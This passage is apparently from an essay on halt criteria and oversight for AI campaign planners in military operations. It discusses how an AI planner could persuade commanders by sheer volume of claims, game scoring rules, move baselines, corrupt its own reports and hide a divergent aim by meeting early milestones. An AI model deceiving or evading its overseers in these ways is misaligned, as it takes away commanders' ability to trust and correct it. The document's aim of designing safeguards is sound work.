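The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the same debaters after extra coaching. The limit cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

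A staff officer who receives 37 reasons to continue can't check them all before the deadline. If the commander is 55% inclined to stop, a shift of 13 points would take him to 42%, and he would continue. The comparison is loose, since agreeing with a policy on a questionnaire isn't the same as deciding to withdraw a division. But it suggests that persuasion is most dangerous in close cases, when a commander is most likely to ask for advice.

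The participants were online volunteers, not officers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Its advantage was somewhat smaller among people who said they knew more about the topic (5.4 points) than among those who said they knew less (7.0 points). When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that later drop doesn't help a commander who has to decide the same day.

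The finding about volume suggests an easy precaution. After a miss, the headquarters could limit the planner's argument for continuing to, for example, 50 words and three factual claims, each of which an officer can check in the time available. The staff should score the miss before they see the argument, so that it can't change the record. A second AI could argue for stopping under the same limits, though this may only add to the claims that nobody has time to check.

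### Automatic and discretionary halts

Since commanders may rationalise continuing an operation, and planners may persuade them to continue, one option is to make the halt automatic. Two of the helicopters lost on the way to Desert One show what can go wrong with automatic halts and with leaving the decision to human judgment.

Procedure required the crew to abort when they got the rotor-blade warning. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff review group found that this helicopter model had flown 38,216 hours without a cracked blade spar. The maintenance depot had inspected 43 blades because of such warnings, and all were sound. The US Air Force let its own version of the helicopter fly for up to five hours after a warning, at up to 130 knots. The formation was averaging about 120 knots and was about three hours from Desert One, so it was within both limits. The crew followed a sensible peacetime rule,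 but the helicopter they abandoned was very likely sound.

The other pilot turned back on his own judgment, about 25 minutes before he would have left the dust and 55 minutes from Desert One. He later said that he would probably have continued had he known that the weather ahead was clear, but nobody told him because of strict radio silence. He also could not know how badly the mission would need his helicopter. With either of these two aircraft, the force would have had the six helicopters it needed.

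An automatic rule therefore needs thresholds that suit the operation, and a person who uses discretion needs the facts. The more expensive the response, the stronger the case for a human decision, particularly because even a good rule will sometimes stop a sound plan. The port coalition might divide the authority like this:

| Response | How it starts | Who can end or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Automatically | The chief of staff, after seeing the results |
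| Hold | Automatically: the software withholds the next irreversible order | The commander, in writing |
| Pause | The commander orders it | The commander |
| Stand-down | The commander must order it once events meet the criterion | A superior who did not choose the plan |

A hold is the safest kind of halt to automate because the software only has to withhold an order. An automatic stand-down would be much more dangerous, since the software might order troops to withdraw across a bridge that had fallen an hour earlier.

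The important feature of the stand-down is that the commander needs a superior's permission to continue. He can still argue that the criterion is wrong, but he has to convince someone with less reason to defend the original choice. Staw's experiment supports this arrangement, and monitoring boards provide a similar separation in medical trials. The arrangement is weaker if the superior also approved the plan, which will often be true of a large campaign.

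Asking a superior also takes time, and the staff has allowed only half a day for deciding whether to return to the old base. If the superior needs a full day, he must decide before the move begins what would justify a return. He could approve the criterion and agree that, if nobody can reach him by the deadline, the commander will order the stand-down. An officer facing immediate danger, such as an ambush on the new road, should be able to stop his own convoy without asking anyone.

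### Policy and the case for speed

Published policy on disengaging military AI is mostly about switching off a machine. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require that people be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a nearly identical principle. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy is broader and less specific, requiring clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

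The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons comes closest to a halt criterion, because it fixes in advance what must happen when events depart from expectations. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. But the directive doesn't cover planning programs, which aren't weapons.

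Switching off the planning software also wouldn't stop the plan. If the port staff shut it down on day 5, the coalition would still have half a supply base at each end of the road. None of these policies requires a headquarters to decide beforehand when it would abandon a campaign that software had planned, so the coalition would have to write that rule itself.

More recent American policy prioritises speed. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a US Navy strategy that repeats the judgment in the Pentagon's wider AI strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what its users want. The Navy's main measure is the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response, on the theory that the force that learns fastest will win a long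 war.

The argument is strong in a campaign. While the coalition reviews its plan, the enemy can lay more mines, and an enemy who trusts his own AI may act several times before the review ends. A coalition that halts whenever it is uneasy could lose to a worse plan carried out quickly. NATO also treats tempo as a way of keeping the initiative. In the port calculation, each of these harms from delay raises S, so the commander should continue at lower odds.

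Tempo is a weaker argument against halt criteria that the coalition has prepared in advance. The coalition does most of the work before the operation, and comparing a log of convoy times with a forecast takes seconds. A commander who learns at dusk on day 4 that the new road is too slow and has the fuel coming from the old base by dawn on day 8 has responded quickly to new data, by the Navy's own measure. One who follows a failing plan without interruption keeps up his tempo but learns nothing. Speed also matters less when an order is irreversible and, according to the planner, can wait a day.

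The push for speed affects who should hold the authority to stop an operation. According to The Decoder, the Navy wants language models and AI agents to run aboard ships and with Marine units even when the enemy has cut their communications. A superior ashore couldn't then approve a decision to continue, or even learn that events had met a halt criterion. The Navy's strategy also provides for an "AI War Council" that would approve certain wartime changes to data sharing and deployment rules in advance. The Navy could approve stand-downs in advance too, so that a captain who loses contact already has the authority to stop.

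## How the planner or the enemy can defeat the criteria

A captain with authority to stop will use it only if evidence against the plan builds up. An AI planner can limit that evidence by forecasting results that are easy to achieve, or by replacing its forecasts when they fail. If the planner's own software also reports the results, a failed forecast may never show up. An enemy who learns the criteria can also fake events to his advantage. Each of these problems has a partial remedy, but none of the remedies can show that the planner shares the commander's aims.

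### Easy and hedged predictions

A planner can offer easy milestones without intending to deceive. If its developers train it on simulated campaigns and keep the versions whose milestones come true most often, they will keep some versions that set easy milestones, such as trucks leaving on time, along with those that predict well how a campaign will go.

The usual way to encourage honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting what he really believes. One such rule charges a penalty of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the port planner believes there is a 70% chance that the bridge will stay open until day 10:

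| Forecast it reports | Penalty if the bridge stays open | Penalty if it closes | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Hedging and exaggerating both raise the expected penalty, so the rule rewards honest forecasts. But it doesn't reward the planner for choosing useful questions. An honest forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a planner that picks its own questions will score best by forecasting near-certainties.

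Scoring the planner's forecasts against the staff's helps. If the planner's probability p is right and the staff's forecast is s, the staff's expected penalty exceeds the planner's by (p − s)². When both give the trucks a 99% chance of leaving, the planner gains nothing. When the planner gives a 95% chance that the enemy reserve will turn towards the new base and the staff gives 20%, the planner's expected gain is 0.56. However, the planner could then score well by forecasting things the staff knows nothing about, such as rainfall in the next province, even if they do not matter to the plan.

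The staff should therefore write most of the questions after reading the orders, and the planner should fill in the probabilities. This also prevents vague wording. When time is short, a separate model could suggest questions, since listing what an order depends on is easier than planning a campaign. But the staff and the second model may both overlook the enemy reserve, so the planner still has to add a few bold forecasts of its own.

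Hedging needs a different check because the port's basic test compares the planner's forecasts with a 60% success rate. If the planner also forecasts 60%, hits and misses both multiply the evidence by 1, so the test can never stop the plan. The staff could bet on a lower rate, but each miss would then add little evidence.

A consistency check can expose some hedging before the operation starts. If the plan can't succeed without a certain step, that step must be at least as likely as success. A planner that gives the coalition an 80% chance of opening the port on time therefore can't give a necessary step only 60%. It could lower its figure for the whole plan, but then the commander might refuse to begin. The check works only for necessary steps, and a planner can often claim that the plan could succeed another way.

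### When accuracy favours the wrong plan

Rewarding accuracy causes another problem if the forecaster also recommends the plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that an expert rewarded this way will prefer plans whose results are easy to predict. Suppose the best plan is equally likely to open the port on day 24, 26, 28 or 30. Under a version of the squared-error rule where higher scores are better, an honest forecast for that plan scores ¼ on average. An honest forecast for a plan that is certain to fail scores 1, so the planner gets a higher score by recommending the plan that fails.

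The planner could also lie about the plan it wants the commander to reject. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains an example from Othman and Sandholm. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%, and the commander will choose whichever has the better forecast. The planner's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the planner is honest, the commander chooses A and the planner scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 on average. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance but forecasts B honestly, the commander chooses B and the planner scores higher, with an average of −0.56. The lie halves the coalition's chance of success, and nobody discovers it because plan A is never tried.

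Oesterheld and Conitzer's remedy is to reward the expert, here the planner, according to how well things turn out, like an employee with shares in the company. The planner then gains by recommending the best plan. But they prove that such a reward can't also give it a positive reason to be honest about the probability of a particular outcome, such as reaching a milestone. Chen, Kash and Ruberry found that getting strictly honest forecasts for every option requires the decision maker to choose partly at random. Even a hopeless plan would then need some chance of selection, which a commander can't reasonably give it.

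Hudson proposes scoring two forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what the other loses. A more predictable plan would help both equally, so neither has a reason to push for it. In small computer experiments, this training improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, but no planner will know them in a war.

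For the port, the most practical approach is probably to have one AI write the plan and another forecast the milestones. The first AI's developers would judge it by results, and the second AI would have no influence over which plan the commander chose. However, the second AI might understand the plan no better than the staff does, and it might share the first one's errors, since language models often make the same ones.

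Separating the jobs also reduces a problem with the theory of scoring rules, most of which assumes that a forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds this assumption stated explicitly as early as 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast affects the event, the honest report generally doesn't have the best expected score.

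A campaign planner has even more influence, because it writes the orders. If a milestone requires half the convoys to finish in under 12 hours, the planner can send the trucks out half empty, and they will arrive on time with too little fuel. The staff can prevent this by pairing the trip times with the amount of fuel delivered, but only if it anticipates the trick.

### Moving the baseline

Even good milestones are useless if the planner can replace them before they count. This is rebaselining, and it can look quite reasonable from day to day. Suppose the port planner keeps updating its forecast for the fuel recovery:

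| Forecast issued | Deliveries recover by |
|---|---|
| Before the operation | Day 7 |
| Day 6 | Day 9 |
| Day 8 | Day 11 |
| Day 10 | Day 13 |

At dawn on day 11, the plan is on schedule by the latest forecast and four days late by the original one. With deliveries still at 60%, the forward units have 1.8 days of fuel, which is less than they need to fall back. (The three-day minimum would have caught this problem during day 8, but most milestones have no such floor.)

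American weapons programmes have a long record of rebaselining. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the example of the F/A-22 fighter. The Pentagon reported that the aircraft's unit cost had fallen by 0.33% in the four months since its latest baseline, but not that it had risen by 72% over 143 months. The programme had rebaselined 14 times. Of the 81 programmes the Pentagon reported on in 2003, 49 had rebaselined more than once.

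GAO accepted new baselines because managers need realistic goals when they can no longer meet the old ones. The port coalition likewise needs both forecasts frozen at approval, to test the plan the commander agreed to, and rolling forecasts, which are a better guide to how much fuel to send tomorrow. Frozen forecasts also become outdated if the commander changes the plan for good reasons, as Grant did twice in a week at Vicksburg.

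If a database keeps every forecast, the coalition can measure delay against both the first and the latest. For each milestone, the database would record each forecast, when the planner issued it and what happened. The daily report would then show both delays side by side.

The evidence should also carry over from one version of the plan to the next. Two opening misses take the port's evidence to 16. If a new version resets it to 1, the planner can miss two more milestones before a third stops the plan. If the evidence carries over, the next miss raises it to 64 and stops the plan. The 5% limit on false stops still holds if the staff tests the planner's current forecasts and sets its own figures before the results are known. But the staff should count only the forecast in force some days before each milestone falls due. Otherwise the planner could cut its forecast from 90% to 5% the evening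 before, and a miss would count as a success.

Congress adopted a similar remedy for weapons. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must notify Congress of large increases in unit cost. A "significant" breach is growth of 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original one, and a "critical" breach is growth of 25% or 50% (Congressional Research Service, *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, 2025). Congress added the original baseline in the defence act for fiscal year 2006 so that the Pentagon couldn't avoid a breach just by setting a new baseline (Schwartz and O'Connor, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, 2016). A programme that grows by 14% before each new baseline never reaches the 15% limit, but the third increase takes it past 30% over the original. GAO's *DOD Cost Overruns* (2011) attributes a rise in reported breaches in 2005 and 2006 to the comparison with the original baseline.

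The law still made an exception for programmes that were already more than 50% over their original baseline in January 2006, by treating the baseline then in force as the "original" one. *Resetting the Baseline*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the renamed F-22A was more than 50% above its first baseline but did not count as a breach.

There will also be good reasons to cancel old milestones, such as an ally withdrawing its troops. One safeguard is to let only the superior who approved the halt criteria cancel a milestone, in writing and before its result is due, and to keep cancelled milestones on the list. The superior would still have to judge whether the plan changed because circumstances changed or because it was failing, and the planner will usually be able to argue that circumstances changed.

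### Who reports the results

A complete record doesn't help if the results in it are wrong. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, warns that commanders see the effects of a decision through the same data systems that informed it. They may then infer an outcome that nobody has observed. The article gives no example from an operation, but the danger is easy to see at the port.

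Suppose ten convoys use the new road and the trackers on six of them fail. The software fills the gaps with the planner's estimate of 10 hours per round trip. The four convoys with working trackers all took 13 hours. The report shows six out of ten convoys finishing in under 12 hours and counts the coalition's milestone as met, although every measurement contradicts the forecast.

People can corrupt reports just as badly without software. In Vietnam, the American command (MACV) hoped to win by killing enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them, and it measured progress largely by counting bodies. Officers who reported low counts risked their promotions. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, led a battalion there. *The War in Numbers*, a 2024 history of the war's statistics, quotes him as saying that callers told him to make up a figure.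 In a U.S. Army War College review, Jones describes a 1974 survey of 173 generals who had commanded in the war. Of the 64% who replied, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated".

The total for enemy losses may still have been about right. *The War in Numbers* (2024) argues that false claims were roughly balanced by men who died from bombing or disease where no American could count them. But a commander also needs to know which battalions and tactics are working, and he can't learn that from invented local figures, even if they add up to a realistic total.

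The figures for enemy strength did clearer damage. A rule to review the strategy if enemy strength passed 300,000 would never have taken effect, even though by the summer of 1967 the evidence pointed to well over 400,000 communist personnel in South Vietnam. The official total was 297,000. MACV's two top generals feared the reaction of the press and suggested leaving out the militias. The published total then fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October because MACV had dropped the militias and political staff. When the Tet Offensive began at the end of January 1968, MACV estimated that North Vietnamese regular units in the South had 55,744 men. By July, it had raised its estimate for January to 93,501.

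Accurate figures can also measure the wrong thing. In 1964, American advisers began judging South Vietnamese coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search more boats but were less likely to find the enemy. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, sees a similar danger in COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planner, because its plans are judged partly by simulated enemy losses. Even if the simulator counts those losses correctly, a plan can score well by killing many enemy soldiers for no useful purpose.

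Collecting more measures isn't enough to fix this. According to War on the Rocks, MACV used many measures besides the body count and ended up with a flood of data that nobody knew how to interpret. A few direct observations would serve the port better. Engineers can time convoys at the bridge, and a supply officer can measure the fuel in the tanks with a rod.

These observers should answer to someone who didn't choose the plan. They can also spot-check the automatic log. If a fifth of its entries are false, checking ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one false entry. The staff should record missing reports as unknown, rather than let the software estimate them, and hold a review if there are too many unknowns.

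Independent observers can still come under pressure. In October 1963, the US State Department's intelligence bureau used the same kind of statistics as the military to argue that the war in Vietnam was going badly. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. Some results also can't be observed directly. Any milestone about the garrison's morale, for example, will depend on inference.

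### What an enemy can fake

An enemy who learns the halt criteria can make a sound plan appear to be failing, or hide the failure of a bad one. The Allied deception before the 1944 Normandy landings shows how useful both could be. The Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and reports from double agents to invent an army group in south-east England, so that Germany would expect the main landing near Calais. The landings in Normandy on 6 June should have cast serious doubt on that expectation.

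Three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, Juan Pujol García, a double agent codenamed Garbo by the British, told the Germans that the landings were a diversion. German commanders stopped reserves already ordered to Normandy and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much his message contributed. But the wider deception hid a real divergence from the German forecast, because it let commanders explain the landings while still expecting the main attack at Calais. It also helped to halt the movement of reserves to Normandy, which would have been the right decision.

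The enemy at the port could do both on a smaller scale. If he learns that the planner expects his reserve to turn towards the new supply base by day 5, he can send a few trucks that way with the radios of a much larger unit. The coalition would record the prediction as correct even though the reserve had stayed at the harbour. To stop a sound plan, he could scatter dummy mines along the new road, so that every convoy had to stop and check them. The convoys would be late, but the delay would be little evidence of whether the rest of the plan was sound. He can pick the milestones that are easiest to upset, even if they matter least.

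The obvious defence is to keep the list of milestones secret. The bridge engineers can time convoys without knowing that their figures count towards a halt. The staff could also write 40 milestones, draw 20 at random and give the sealed list to the superior. An enemy who can upset five of the 40 could pick five that count if he knew the list, but by guessing he would hit only 2.5 on average. However, an enemy with a similar AI planner might work out the likely milestones without stealing the list, and coalition partners who can't see it can't check that the commander is following it.

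Holding back irreversible orders before considering a stand-down also means that an enemy who fakes a miss gains a day's delay instead of a withdrawal, although he can try again the next day.

Milestones about the coalition's own fuel are harder to fake than milestones about enemy movements, but the bold forecasts that test an opaque plan fastest are often about the enemy. Using two kinds of source helps if the enemy has to fool them separately. If he has a 20% chance of fooling each, he has only a 4% chance of fooling both. But a skilled enemy coordinates his deception across sources, as the Allies did in 1944 when they used agents, radio signals and dummy equipment to support the same false story.

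### Accurate forecasts and different aims

Even if the forecasts are demanding and the reports are true, they show only that the planner understands the war, not that it is pursuing the commander's aims. Two equally capable planners with different aims might both need fuel at the front and a clear channel. They would be equally likely to meet those milestones, so after 20 milestones met, the commander would know no more about his planner's aims than he did at the start.

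This could happen by accident. Perhaps the developers rewarded the planner for both seizing ground and destroying enemy units, but gave more points for destruction. The planner clears the channel by day 25, as forecast. On day 28, it orders a bombardment of the quays, where the last defenders are sheltering. Until then, the same orders serve both aims, so the milestones give no warning.

A planner hiding a different aim would have an even better reason to meet its early milestones. Garbo's controllers had him send the Germans true information, including a warning of the invasion timed to arrive too late to help, to make them more likely to believe his later lies. Researchers have found that some AI systems behave differently when they appear to be under test.

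One reply is to extend the milestones to side effects and resources. The staff could ask how many quays will be usable on day 30, how many civilians will have fled and how much ammunition the plan will use. A planner whose plan would destroy the quays must either forecast their loss, which lets the commander reject the plan, or make a false forecast. These questions help because planners with different aims should give different answers or produce different results. The staff would also catch an honest mismatch, like the badly chosen reward, before the operation begins.

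The criteria are weaker against a planner that gives false answers. A false forecast about the quays on day 30 becomes obvious only on day 28, when the quays are already in ruins. Tracking resources can give an earlier warning, because the ammunition for the bombardment has to reach the harbour first, and an unexplained stockpile would be a reason for a hold. But an opaque plan contains many unexplained uses of resources, and some of them, such as the supply-base move on day 3, may be sound. A strict rule against such orders would block much of what makes the plan better than a human one, while a loose rule would allow the stockpile.

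The staff also has to think of what it wants to protect from side effects. An officer who remembers the quays might forget the pipes that bring drinking water to the city. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows in a simple model that audits allow scoring rules that discourage a forecaster from manipulating events. An audit of a campaign would need someone who could tell a manipulative order from a clever one, which the staff can't do with an opaque plan. The score might also have no effect on a planner with another aim.

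The commander can at least limit how much the last steps depend on the planner. Once the channel is clear on day 25, his staff could plan the final five days itself and forbid any attack on the quays. The planner could then no longer order the bombardment on day 28. The coalition would lose any advantage the planner had found for those days, and any harm hidden in earlier orders would remain.
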